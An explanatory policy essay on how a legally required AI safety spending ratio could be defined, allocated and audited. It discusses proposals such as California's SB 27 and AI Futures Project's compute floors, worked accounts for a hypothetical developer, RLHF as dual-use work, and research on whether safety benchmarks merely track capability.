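# Classifying, allocating and auditing AI safety spending under a legally required ratio

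## What a safety spending ratio is and who has proposed one

A safety spending ratio is a rule that requires a company developing artificial intelligence to devote at least a set share of its resources to safety. The share is the spending that counts as safety divided by some larger total, such as the company's whole research and development budget. A developer that spends $200m of a $1,000m budget on safety has a safety share of 20%, and would break a law that requires at least 25%.

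The resources can be money or compute. Compute means the use of AI chips, and a company can measure it in chip-hours, arithmetic operations or what the chips cost. The choice between money and compute matters because a research group with many people and few chips makes up a much larger share of a budget than of chip use. As of December 2026, no AI developer has gone through an audit under such a ratio, whether for money or compute, so most of what anyone can say about how one would work comes from proposals or analogies with other fields.

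The ratio is easy to calculate once a regulator has settled three questions. The first is what counts as safety, which is hard to define because much of the work that makes a model safer also makes it more capable or easier to sell (called dual-use work). The second is how to divide shared costs, such as a building, a management team, or a single training run whose product both the sales staff and the safety researchers need. The third is how an outsider can check the company's figure. For a company that falls short, relabeling existing work as safety is much cheaper than doing more safety work.

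### The work that a ratio has to sort

Developers build a large language model in stages. In pretraining, the model gains most of its general knowledge and ability by learning to predict the next fragment of text across a very large collection of documents. This takes a lot of compute, and hardly anyone would call it safety work.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) comes afterwards. People judge the model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give more of the answers those people prefer. This teaches the model both to refuse to help with a weapon and to be a pleasant, obedient assistant that customers will pay for, so RLHF is the standard example of dual-use work.

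Interpretability is the study of which patterns inside a model correspond to which concepts, and of the steps by which the model arrives at an answer. Evaluations test what a model can do and how it tends to behave, such as whether it could help a novice carry out a cyberattack, or whether it deceives its users when it has something to gain. Most developers also have people working on alignment, which is research into getting models to pursue the goals their developers intend, and on preventing misuse. Alignment and misuse prevention are the easiest to count as safety, and are likely to be a small part of most developers' budgets.

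### From a third of research budgets to a quarter of all compute

The best-known early call for a safety spending ratio came in October 2023, when Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of the methods behind current AI, and some two dozen co-authors urged large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. *Science* published a version of the paper in May 2024. Because the proposal was voluntary, its co-authors didn't need to define "safety" and "ethical use" precisely or decide whether RLHF counted. "Ethical use" plausibly includes work on bias or privacy that a narrower definition would leave out. OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20% of its compute for alignment research was also voluntary.

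*How to pace the US frontier*, a 2026 set of policy options from AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, contains a proposal that would be more useful to a regulator. More than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies (those building the most capable models) had just signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. One option the paper offers in response would require companies to spend at least 70% of their compute on serving outside customers (running finished models for them) and at least 25% on safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable.

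The 25% is much stricter than the earlier third because it is a share of all the compute a company has, while Bengio, Hinton and their co-authors proposed a third of research budgets. If 70% of compute goes to customers, only 30% remains for research of any kind, and safety takes 25 of those 30 points. That is five sixths of research compute, two and a half times the share proposed in 2023.

The purpose has also shifted. AI Futures Project wants to slow the growth of capabilities, and the floors are partly meant to direct how companies use the chips they can no longer use to advance capabilities. Companies can use them to serve customers, which earns revenue, and to do safety research, which needs compute anyway. A company could also meet the safety floor by donating compute to outside safety nonprofits.

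The group would start the floor at something like 5% rather than 25%, so that little would be lost if companies in effect spent all of it on capabilities. Regulators would then adjust the scheme until it seemed to yield safety progress without too much capability progress, and only then raise the floor. The main version relies on making companies publish the work, which avoids the need to distinguish safety research from capability research. In another version, which the group calls competitive with its favourite, auditors would confirm that the compute goes to safety research and estimate how much the company would gain by building any resulting capability insights into its leading models. The floor would then move with the size of that gain.

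The group's own forecast assumes a fair amount of leakage, meaning compute that counts as safety spending but also advances capabilities. It models the floors as starting when AI can fully automate software engineering, a milestone it calls Automated Coder. It then assumes that the safety compute advances capabilities as much as an extra 5% of total compute spent on them directly, which is a fifth of the safety allocation. The group assumed this fraction rather than measuring it, and it could be too high or too low.

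A company could also get around the customer floor by having an outside firm use its models to generate training data, booking the compute as customer service, and then taking the data back. AI Futures Project would prevent this by having companies agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside and not to train on customers' data. So an auditor of compute shares would have to check the compute booked to customers as well as to safety, because either could include capability work.

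In the long run, the group would prefer to have independent assessors estimate each company's risk and to cap that risk. It argues that a constant percentage gains most of its extra time while AI is still relatively weak, when the time is least valuable. But shares of compute are easier to verify than risk estimates, and a government would find it harder to use them against a single company it disliked.

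### California's SB 27

On 7 December 2026 Josh Becker, a Democratic state senator from Menlo Park, introduced Senate Bill 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which includes a required share of spending for safety. The bill mainly targets recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more capable AI systems. The San Francisco Focal's *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026) reported that Becker has said he fears capabilities could grow explosively and outrun human control.

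The first requirement to take effect would be for large frontier developers to publish a monthly report on how they divide their compute, which independent evaluators would verify. Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*, which draws on Becker's press release, lists the categories as risk mitigation, research and development, and serving customers. Others describe the split more loosely. White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* describes it as between AI safety research and advancing innovation, and The San Francisco Focal's *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) describes it as between safety work and advancing capabilities.

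These wordings would produce different numbers. A filter that screens a chatbot's live traffic for dangerous requests mitigates risk but is not research, so it fits the first description but not White's. A company would also have some grounds for counting the filter as part of serving customers, since it runs only because customers are using the product. RLHF is similarly hard to classify between the other two categories. Companies would face these problems in their first monthly report, whether or not the state ever set a minimum.

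The minimum under SB 27 depends on the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates California's response to disasters. As Data Governance Signal describes the bill, the office could limit compute, delay or restrict a developer's internal use of models that automate AI research, and require developers to devote at least a set share of their compute to risk mitigation. The office would apparently choose the percentage, whereas AI Futures Project proposed a ratio with a specific number.

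Before using any of these powers, the office would need regulatory findings and a review of less burdensome options. According to The San Francisco Focal's *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026), the key finding is that AI is advancing so fast that it could endanger security or leave developers unable to control what they have built. The article attributes the findings to lawmakers, but the office itself seems more likely to make them, since the power belongs to an executive agency. Either way, the findings concern the speed of AI progress. Evidence that a company was neglecting safety might therefore not be enough to impose a minimum share, and a company with an excellent safety record could still be subject to one.

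Other limits seem to apply without waiting for such a finding. Developers would face a cap on the share of compute they devote to self-improvement, and a waiting period before they could use a new model internally to train others. The emergency office would review and adjust both every quarter, The San Francisco Focal reported. *RTFB*, a close reading of the bill by Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), a newsletter writer who supports it, lists "minimums to spend on safety and security" alongside the cap and the waiting period, with no mention of a trigger. Including security could add a lot to the ratio's numerator, because guarding a model against theft is expensive and companies have strong commercial reasons to do it anyway.

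Becker said the bill would apply to the five laboratories moving fastest, but didn't name them. SB 53, California's existing law on AI transparency, already uses the term "large frontier developer". According to a California Assembly committee analysis, legislators raised the revenue threshold for that term from $100m to $500m while considering SB 53. If SB 27 uses the same definition, it would apply to any company above the threshold, and the number of companies covered could change from five. When Becker introduced SB 27, it was still undecided who would pay for the independent evaluation and how much.

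The sixth section covers penalties, and the fifth contains the compute cap and what Mowshowitz calls a speed limit. For a safety share, the design of the penalty matters at least as much as its size. If a law only fines a company for missing the minimum, the company has a reason to count too much as safety, which makes the auditor's job harder. A fine for misreporting would give it a reason to classify its work accurately. AI Futures Project thinks that if penalties are harsh enough, interviews with whistleblowers and legal protection for them might be enough to verify compute shares, though it would still prefer on-site auditors.

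State Attorney General Rob Bonta is sponsoring the bill with two advocacy groups, Encode and the Secure AI Project. Bonta had sued OpenAI the month before, alleging that it failed to secure and monitor models during testing, and he presents the bill as a response to the problems behind that case. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who now works on AI standards, spoke for the bill at its launch. According to White, Adler argued that companies know of basic safety practices but skip them for fear of falling behind. That is a decent argument for a minimum in particular, because no company loses ground by meeting a requirement that its competitors must also meet.

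Mowshowitz lists some supporters from the companies the bill would regulate, including Jason Wolfe and Leo Gao of OpenAI and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. Nanda called SB 27 urgent, along with a companion bill, AB 1, which would place embedded evaluators with developers, and he hoped that Google would back both. Mowshowitz himself endorses the bill reluctantly. A year earlier he would not have endorsed such a bill, because he feared the state would apply it badly or too harshly. He changed his mind because he thinks recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away.

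The clearest doubt about the method came from Roon, a pseudonymous commentator on AI, who liked other parts of SB 27 but worried about its use of fractional compute caps. One reason to share that worry is that a fraction does not limit the total amount, so a company that doubles its chips can double its capability work and stay at the same percentage. A safety minimum set as a fraction, however, grows with the company, while a fixed sum would become outdated. One could therefore reasonably dislike the cap and accept the minimum.

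As of 8 December 2026, SB 27 is a proposal, and its terms can change. The session begins in earnest on 4 January 2027. Governor Gavin Newsom, who vetoed a major AI safety bill two years earlier, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra have both said they support new AI measures, but The San Francisco Focal did not report that either had endorsed SB 27.

### An invented developer

The accounts below are for a hypothetical developer that spends $1,000m a year on research and development. A hypothetical law requires it to spend 25% of that money on safety. The $1,000m excludes the cost of serving customers, which SB 27's three categories would include in the total.

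| Activity | Compute ($m) | Staff ($m) | Total ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability work, including pretraining | 480 | 110 | 590 |
| RLHF and similar training | 120 | 40 | 160 |
| Evaluations | 50 | 20 | 70 |
| Interpretability | 20 | 15 | 35 |
| Dedicated alignment and misuse work | 30 | 15 | 45 |
| Shared costs (buildings, management, security) | – | – | 100 |
| Total | 700 | 200 | 1,000 |

The law requires the company to spend $250m on safety, or 25%. If only the dedicated work counts, the company has spent $45m, a safety share of 4.5%. Including interpretability raises the share to 8%, and also including evaluations raises it to 15%. Adding RLHF brings the total to $310m, or 31%, so the company meets the requirement only if RLHF counts.

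An auditor might try to settle this by counting half of the RLHF spending as safety. The company's safety spending is then $230m, or 23%, and it still fails. But that figure includes none of the $100m of shared costs, even though the safety teams use the buildings. If the company spreads the shared costs in proportion to each activity's other spending, every $9 of safety work picks up another $1, and the $230m becomes about $256m, or 25.6%. The company then passes without doing any more safety work, because it used an accounting convention that most people would find reasonable.

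If the regulator counts no RLHF as safety spending and leaves the shared costs out of the numerator, the safety share is 15%. The company could reach 25% by moving $100m from capability work to safety. It could also keep its capability work and add about $133m of new safety spending, which is more than $100m because new spending also raises the total. Or it could leave safety spending at $150m and cut $400m of capability work, reducing the total to $600m. Whether this last option is a loophole depends on the purpose of the law. The cut would add no safety research, but it would slow progress a great deal, which is what AI Futures Project wants.

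The company could also make up the missing $100m at almost no cost by describing about a sixth of its capability spending as safety work. If that description is accepted, the company can report 25% without changing what it does.

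## Tests for deciding whether work counts as safety

A law that sets a minimum share of spending for safety needs a test for deciding which work counts. At least five tests are plausible, and each would require an auditor to look for different evidence.

| Test | Work counts as safety if | What an auditor would examine |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | the company did it mainly to make its models safer | Proposals and approvals from before the work began |
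| Statutory list | it matches an activity on a list in the law or its regulations | A description of the work |
| Additionality | the company would not have done it without the law | Past spending and the commercial value of the work |
| Net effect | it improves safety more than it improves capability | Measurements of both, before and after |
| Publication | the company releases the code and results | The released material, compared with internal records |

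A law could also combine them, for example by listing activities and then counting only those with published results.

### Purpose and lists

A purpose test suits research because much research fails. An interpretability project that finds nothing is still an attempt to make models safer, and a company that got credit only for successes would avoid ideas that were more likely to fail.

A test based on purpose is hard to apply because companies usually have several reasons for funding something. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) points out that RLHF began as a safety technique. A researcher on an RLHF team may care mostly about preventing dangerous answers, while the executive who approved the budget wants a better product. The law would have to specify whose purpose counts. The company also writes most of the evidence, and once a minimum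 is in force, its staff will learn to mention safety in every proposal.

An auditor could avoid the question of motives by looking at what the work is about. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a Georgetown University project, does this for research papers in *How we define AI safety*. It counts a paper only if its main subject relates directly to making AI systems do their job with few harmful side effects in real use. A paper about something else doesn't count just because it briefly discusses impact. A paper on a more efficient training method probably wouldn't count either, even though better accuracy can make a model more robust.

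The observatory supplements this with lists of what counts as safety research. Robustness (how well a model copes with unusual or hostile inputs), explainability, alignment, monitoring and bias normally count. Most privacy research is excluded, as is using AI to solve safety problems in other fields, such as detecting cyber intrusions. If a paper's subject is unclear, the observatory leaves it out. A law would need a default like this for borderline projects, because it determines whether the company must show that a project counts or the regulator must show that it doesn't.

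With a list of what counts as safety, a company can work out its share in advance, and an auditor doesn't have to guess at motives. Tax law also uses lists for research credits. But reasonable people would write very different lists. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines a blueprint for federal regulation that OpenAI published in June 2026. The blueprint confines safety to catastrophic risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, recursive self-improvement and loss of control. It leaves out privacy, discrimination and fraud. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, uses a much broader definition. In an August 2026 report, it suggested that companies might move resources from risky automated research into safety, in which it included work on making society more resilient. An AI tool for detecting intrusions might therefore count for the institute but not for the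 observatory.

Khan thinks that OpenAI's narrow definition of safety is defensible but also convenient for developers, because it leaves more of the burden to government. Under a spending minimum, the same developers would want a broad definition, because a narrow one makes the minimum harder to reach.

Lists also go out of date. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, an analysis of papers at three large machine-learning conferences, found almost no work on dangerous-capability evaluations, monitoring or deceptive models in the early 2020s. All three have since become recognised areas, and a list from 2021 could easily have missed them. Legal lists are slow to update. Khan notes that US agencies generally have to consult the public before revising binding rules, and that a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years later.

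### How consistently people label research as safety

Purpose tests and lists both depend on different people reaching the same answer from the same description. Several groups have tried this with published papers.

Staff at the Emerging Technology Observatory read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 papers and marked each as safety research or not. Other researchers independently marked 256 of them, and their marks matched the staff's 75% of the time, according to the observatory's *Documentation*. This is not very good, given that two people marking papers by coin toss would agree 50% of the time. It is even less impressive because the staff had revised the definition several times after testing it on papers.

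The observatory then trained a classifier to imitate those labels. People had accepted 73% of the papers that the classifier tagged as safety, and it found 80% of the papers that people had accepted. The wrongly tagged papers partly offset the missed ones, so the classifier would tag about 9% more papers than people did, and a true safety share of 15% would come out at about 16.4%. That is somewhat reassuring for a ratio, since the total matters more than any single label. But a company that describes its own projects would push the errors in one direction, and they would no longer offset each other.

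*From Interpretability to Control* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) sorts 144 papers from a workshop on trustworthy language processing into six topics. One author and two language models followed the same instructions, and all three chose exactly the same topics for 60% of the papers. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For privacy, each model's kappa with the human was about 0.88. For ethics and safety, which the study treats as one topic, the two models' kappas were 0.53 and 0.51, the lowest for any topic.

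Both models also matched the human on more than 90% of all the individual decisions. This much higher figure is weak evidence that they can identify safety papers, because only 20 of the 144 papers ended up under ethics and safety, and someone who never used that label would still be right about it 86% of the time.

The low kappa is weaker evidence than it appears that safety work is hard to tell from capability work. All the papers came from a workshop on trust, and some of the confusion was over whether an attack on a model's safeguards belonged under safety or robustness, a distinction that would not matter under a law that counted both.

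Delaney and colleagues, at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, found 80 safety papers published by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024, and put each in the single category that fitted best. The largest category, with 39% of the papers, was improving human feedback, which includes RLHF and related methods. Interpretability accounted for 24%. Delaney and colleagues see no clear boundary between safety and capability research.

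Their count also depended heavily on where they looked. They had to correct the paper after a coding error left out relevant work. A reader then complained in the LessWrong discussion of *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* that the data missed about half of Google DeepMind's interpretability output and mislabelled two papers. The labels were provisional ones from GPT-4o, which the team had since reviewed. But the papers really were missing, because the team had searched only for certain words in titles and for papers that the companies linked on their own websites. The team also accepted each company's view of what counted as a paper. An auditor who likewise accepted each company's view of what counted as a safety project would reward the company with the loosest standard.

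Under broader definitions of safety, some of the companies that publish the most safety research are unexpected. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI safety* page lists 93 articles from 2019 to 2024 by Robert Bosch, the German maker of car parts and appliances. That is more than Delaney and colleagues found for the three AI companies together, although over a longer period. Much of Bosch's total may be research on reliable driving systems, which would fit the observatory's definition but is not what most people who want a safety minimum for AI developers have in mind.

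Estimates of safety's share of AI research vary too. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* reported the observatory's figure of 2% of all AI research. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* gives 4.2% of 55,794 conference papers since 2019, and 8.3% for 2026. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, found 1,178 safety and reliability papers among 9,439 on generative AI, or 12.5%. The figures differ partly because they cover different years and kinds of paper, and partly because they define safety differently. The conference analysis excludes explainability and fairness, while the observatory includes both. The conference analysis also used a language model to sort the papers and gives no accuracy figure, though it notes that the boundary with neighbouring topics seems inherently fuzzy.

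Auditors inside a company might do better than any of these readers, since they could interview staff and follow a project from start to finish instead of reading an abstract. But they would also face people with money at stake in the answer, which the readers in these studies did not.

### Additionality and net effect

An additionality test counts only safety spending that the law causes. If a company was always going to spend $45m on alignment, counting that money gets the public nothing extra. But applied literally to a minimum share, the test produces absurd results. A developer that had always spent 30% of its budget on safety would have a safety share of zero, while one that had neglected safety until the law passed could have a high share. A regulator could count only increases over past spending, but companies would then have a reason to cut safety spending before the law took effect.

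The idea works better for whole categories of work. Delaney and colleagues considered three incentives for companies to do safety research: reputation, regulation and making their products more useful. RLHF does well on usefulness, and it also prevents the offensive answers that embarrass a company. They found few or no papers, and expected incentives to grow little, in three other areas:

- multi-agent safety, which deals with risks from AI systems interacting with one another;
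- safety by design, such as building systems with formal proofs about how they will behave;
- model organisms of misalignment, which are simple models that researchers build to display deception or other worrying behaviour, so that they can test remedies.

A regulator could give extra credit for work like this, but it would have to rely on a forecast of what companies will want to do. The law would also change what they want to do, because regulation is one of their incentives.

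A net-effect test comes closest to what most supporters of a minimum want. A project's name and motive would not matter, and RLHF would count if it increased models' safety more than their capability. But that comparison requires measuring both effects on a common scale. Capability is easier to measure, and AI Futures Project suggests using something like the Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives a model a single overall score. Khan notes that there is no accepted safety measure for loss of control or recursive self-improvement, two of the four risks in OpenAI's blueprint. Auditors who can measure a project's capability gain but not its safety gain will tend to reject useful safety work.

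Benchmarks can help classify particular techniques, including RLHF. But a company has to report its safety share every year, and research can take much longer than that to make anything safer or more capable.

### The publication rule

A publication test avoids most of these judgments, which is why AI Futures Project prefers it. The group credits Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, with inspiring the idea. Companies would publish the results of everything they ran on their safety compute. They would also publish the code, apart from agreed exceptions such as code that reveals a model's architecture. Researchers could ask outside auditors to allow more redactions case by case. The auditors would see the full records and would have instructions to make sure that companies published any capability progress.

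The argument has three steps:

1. Regulators cannot reliably separate safety research from capability research. The company knows much more about the work than they do, and most projects are a mixture.
2. A company that has to publish a capability finding bears the full cost of the compute behind it, but shares the benefit with all its competitors.
3. Companies will therefore do their capability research elsewhere, and have no reason to use the safety allocation for it.

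The claim about regulators is partly right. Readers agree about most papers, and nobody would mistake a large pretraining run for safety work. They disagree about the work in between, which for the example developer means RLHF, evaluations and interpretability. Together these cost $265m, more than the $250m that the law requires, so the claim holds where it matters most. The rule does not remove the problem entirely. It was supposed to spare auditors from judging what counts as capability progress, but they must still do so to stop companies from redacting it.

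The claim about costs and benefits seems weaker insofar as it relies on the cost of compute. The company has to spend the allocation on something, so the chips cost it the same whether they run safety or capability experiments. The real deterrent is the help it would give competitors, which should weigh heavily on a company in the lead. A company that is behind has less to give away, since the leader may already know the technique, and it might gain more from improving its own product than it loses when others improve theirs.

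*Could internal model transparency tame the AI race*, an essay that proposes making AI companies share their internal models with each other's researchers, runs into the same difficulty. It concedes that companies would still want to build better coding models, because those models earn so much revenue. Sharing also need not benefit everyone equally. In the essay's example, Google DeepMind has better scientific data than Anthropic, so it can use Anthropic's coding model to build a better science model than Anthropic can. By the same logic, a company could publish methods that work best with data it keeps private.

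AI Futures Project estimates that about 67% of algorithmic progress would leak under its *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, which would make nearly all AI research public, though it calls this figure very rough. Some progress consists of improvements to large datasets, which would be harder to extract. The group's proposal for US companies covers only safety compute, and the exception for architecture could reduce the figure further, since architectural improvements are the group's example of progress that publication would reveal.

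Even then, companies might not keep capability research out of the safety allocation, because they used to publish such research by choice. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a reprint of the Institute for Progress report, notes that OpenAI released details of GPT-3's architecture, training and data in 2020. In 2022 Google published detailed scaling laws, which relate a model's capabilities to its size, data and training compute. The report calls for companies to return to that openness, which implies that they have moved away from it. The deterrent is therefore probably stronger now than in 2020, at least for companies that keep their best methods secret. It would have little effect on a company that already releases its models and methods.

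If companies did publish capability findings, lagging companies would catch up sooner, so a law meant to slow AI development could backfire. The essay on sharing internal models acknowledges that its own proposal would probably speed up overall progress in the short term.

AI Futures Project concedes that forced disclosure may also make the safety research less relevant. A company that has to disclose everything in an experiment will not want to use its current production code and algorithms. It may study an older or simpler system instead, and the results might not apply to the models that people are worried about. The exceptions and appeals are supposed to reduce this problem, but they also give companies ways to hide things. Khan makes this objection to OpenAI's blueprint, which would let developers redact trade secrets and proprietary information, categories that she calls "broad enough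 to absorb almost anything". She proposes that developers file an unredacted version with a regulator and that someone rule on disputed redactions. AI Futures Project's auditors would do much the same job, so the objection applies less to its proposal than to OpenAI's.

Some safety research is also dangerous to publish. Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, warn that AI findings can contribute to catastrophic risk. Delaney and colleagues think interpretability research is relatively unproblematic to release, but that some work on resisting attacks is safer unpublished because attackers could learn from it how to get past the defences. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* adds that if companies cannot keep results private, they may avoid research that makes them look bad, such as evaluations of how their models misbehave. It calls the likely outcome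 "safety theater". A publication test alone would therefore put some of the most useful evaluations at a disadvantage, because they are risky to release and unflattering to the company.

Besides its effect on incentives, the rule could let other developers use the safety findings. *Total research transparency would be nice* also argues that outsiders, especially researchers at competing companies, would be well placed to spot violations. That essay is about much wider disclosure, which it admits would be very hard to achieve. A rule limited to the safety allocation would require less disclosure, but outsiders would see less of what the company does with the rest of its compute.

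AI Futures Project's alternative is for auditors to check what the compute is for and estimate any capability gains. This is a purpose test followed by half of a net-effect test. It brings back the classification problem, but companies could run experiments on their latest systems without giving them away. Auditors could also estimate the capability gain for the allocation as a whole, which may be easier than sorting every project. If they judged that a fifth of the allocation in effect went to capabilities, a regulator could raise the minimum to 31.25% so that safety still got 25% of the company's compute. The group gives no formula, and any real estimate would be contentious, but errors would at least be visible in one number.

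A workable law would probably combine tests, using a list to exclude obvious capability work and requiring publication only for disputed categories such as RLHF. Companies could then keep dangerous evaluation results private and still count the evaluations as safety work.

### Three definitions applied to one set of accounts

Before any shared costs, three definitions give the example developer very different safety shares.

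| What counts as safety | Amount ($m) | Safety share | Compared with the 25% minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated alignment and misuse work only | 45 | 4.5% | $205m short |
| Dedicated work, interpretability and half of evaluations | 115 | 11.5% | $135m short |
| Dedicated work, interpretability, all evaluations and RLHF | 310 | 31% | $60m over |

A strict purpose test could produce the 4.5%. The 11.5% would make sense if half the evaluations look for dangerous behaviour and the other half measure general performance, which the company would want to know anyway. A statutory list that names RLHF and evaluations would produce the 31%, although the company does the same work in each case.

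A publication test gives no fixed figure, because the company could pass by publishing $250m of work from any part of its budget. Under a strict additionality test, the share would be zero if the company had planned all of this work before the law existed.

Counting RLHF as safety makes the largest difference, but it is not enough for the company to pass. Dedicated work and RLHF together come to 20.5%, and interpretability brings the total to 24%. The company would still need to count another $10m, which is one seventh of its evaluation spending.

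## RLHF and interpretability as hard cases

The example developer spends $160m on RLHF, the standard case of dual-use work, and $35m on interpretability. Interpretability has a clearer safety purpose, but learning how a model works could also help a company build a better one.

### How RLHF works and why companies adopted it

OpenAI's InstructGPT is a well-documented early example. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how they made it from GPT-3 with the help of 40 contractors:

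1. The contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This used about 13,000 prompts.
2. The contractors ranked different answers to the same prompt. From rankings on about 33,000 prompts, the team trained a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer a contractor would prefer.
3. The model answered another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and the team adjusted the first model to earn higher scores.

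Contractors preferred the answers of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, they preferred the tuned one 85% of the time. Tuning also improved safety in some ways. On tasks such as summarising a supplied text, the tuned models made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3, and they produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs when asked to be respectful. They did no better on two tests of bias. A company that cared only about its product would have had good reason to do the same work.

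The training also made the model worse at some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues call this an "alignment tax", and they greatly reduced it by mixing some of the original pretraining objective back in. This fix was capability work within an alignment project, so an auditor could reasonably classify it as either safety or capability spending.

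RLHF for language models began as alignment research. Paul Christiano, who worked on it at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, explains why in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He thought the simplest plausible way to align a model was to have people rate its actions and train it towards the ones they rated highly. He expected this to run into trouble once people could no longer tell whether an action was good. But the more elaborate methods he had in mind also relied on expensive human judgments, and most researchers he talked to thought even the basic version was impractical, so he worked on that first. Under a purpose test based on the reasons for starting it, this work would have counted as safety.

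It is much less clear that the test would count what companies do now. Post-training, the stage after pretraining that includes RLHF, now also includes a lot of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable outcomes. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a study of safety training at Anthropic, reports that the mix of capability-focused training tasks is changing and growing rapidly. The generic data in one of its experiments was mostly benign material such as maths and coding, with a small amount on being helpful, honest and harmless.

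Team names don't help much in classifying this spending either. According to Anthropic's *Alignment* page, the alignment team develops training to make Claude helpful, harmless and honest, and works on its "ideal persona". Customers pay for a helpful assistant with a pleasant persona, so this work also has commercial value.

### The dispute over RLHF's net effect

Some people in AI safety argued that RLHF research had done more harm than good, mainly because it made models more useful and profitable and so hastened dangerous capabilities. Christiano replied that RLHF wasn't very important to revenue at the time, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. He also thought that others would increasingly have developed it anyway, and that if they hadn't, the world would have underestimated AI for longer and then faced a more abrupt change.

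Many readers found the claim about revenue hard to accept because ChatGPT had come out two months earlier. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Oliver Habryka guessed that ChatGPT was equivalent to about $10bn of extra investment in capabilities, and gave RLHF most of the credit. Christiano gave more credit to how easy ChatGPT was for ordinary people to use.

Habryka and Christiano disagreed less than it first seemed. Habryka was thinking of $10bn out of total AI investment of $200bn to $500bn, and Christiano was happy to accept an increase of 2–5%. Christiano guessed that this would bring forward artificial general intelligence by a week or two at most. Habryka still thought the money would be perhaps three to five times as effective at speeding up progress as other AI investment, because more of it would go directly towards general intelligence.

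The main remaining question was how good a product companies could have built without RLHF. Critics pointed to Sydney, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which they thought behaved too badly to be commercially viable. But the claim that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF was a guess. Commenters also compared two OpenAI models, one with RLHF and one without, but OpenAI may have trained them on different data.

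The dispute over whether researchers should have developed RLHF when they did matters less for a spending ratio than it might seem, because a law passed now would apply to companies that already depend on it. Even Christiano, who played down RLHF's commercial value in 2023, expected that value to grow. Companies therefore probably don't need legal encouragement to keep doing RLHF.

His view of what should count as alignment research is more useful to a regulator. He rejects treating any improvement to RLHF as alignment progress, and wants each project to come with an argument that it addresses an important failure. His examples include a model that seems to know something it doesn't tell its users, and training models to answer correctly when people can't easily check the answers. If a law adopted this standard, some RLHF research would count, but most routine training of a commercial assistant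 probably wouldn't.

### Which safety benchmarks rise with capability

A regulator might try to settle such arguments with measurements. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models that score well on safety benchmarks are simply the more capable ones. The title is the paper's term for presenting capability gains as safety progress.

They combined each model's results on 12 standard capability tests into a single score, weighting the tests to capture as much of the variation between models as possible. For 26 chat models, the score captured about 71% of that variation. They then ranked the models by this score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how well the rankings matched. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, 0% means they are unrelated, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. A higher safety score always means a safer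 model, so a negative correlation means that more capable models tend to be less safe.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Not repeating common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would like | 79% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science, used in research on supervising stronger models | 78% |
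| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to get past safeguards | −31% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −50% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −67% |
| WMDP biosecurity | Lacking knowledge that could help with biological weapons | −88% |

Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks largely track capability. The capability tests correlated with each other at 67.5% on average, so TruthfulQA was at least as good a guide to capability as a typical capability test.

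Companies use RLHF both to make answers more likeable and to make models resist jailbreaks. Likeability correlates strongly with capability but jailbreak resistance doesn't, which gives some support to treating the two kinds of training differently.

But correlations across models can't show what a particular project achieved. All the models in the main analysis had already been through chat or instruction training. If they all benefited from it roughly equally, the remaining differences in how much people like their answers would come mostly from capability, even if the training had helped enormously. The benefit can be large: people preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's even when the tuned model had less than a hundredth as many parameters. Ren and colleagues also analysed models without this training, and the correlation for MT-Bench was still 64%. Some of the best of these models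 beat many chat models.

The Brier score illustrates the difference between comparing models and comparing methods. It measures how far a model's stated probabilities are from what turns out to be true. Across chat models it has a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, so it is a poor measure of calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right. But if researchers use it to compare two methods on the same model, it may isolate calibration. An auditor would therefore want safety and capability results for the same model with and without the safety training. Ren and colleagues warn that researchers have often abandoned such controls when a benchmark became popular, but a law could require them.

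A low correlation doesn't prove that work is worthwhile either. A model that refuses every request will resist jailbreaks, but nobody would want to use it. The models in the study are far weaker than today's. Ren and colleagues recommend rechecking the benchmarks as training methods change.

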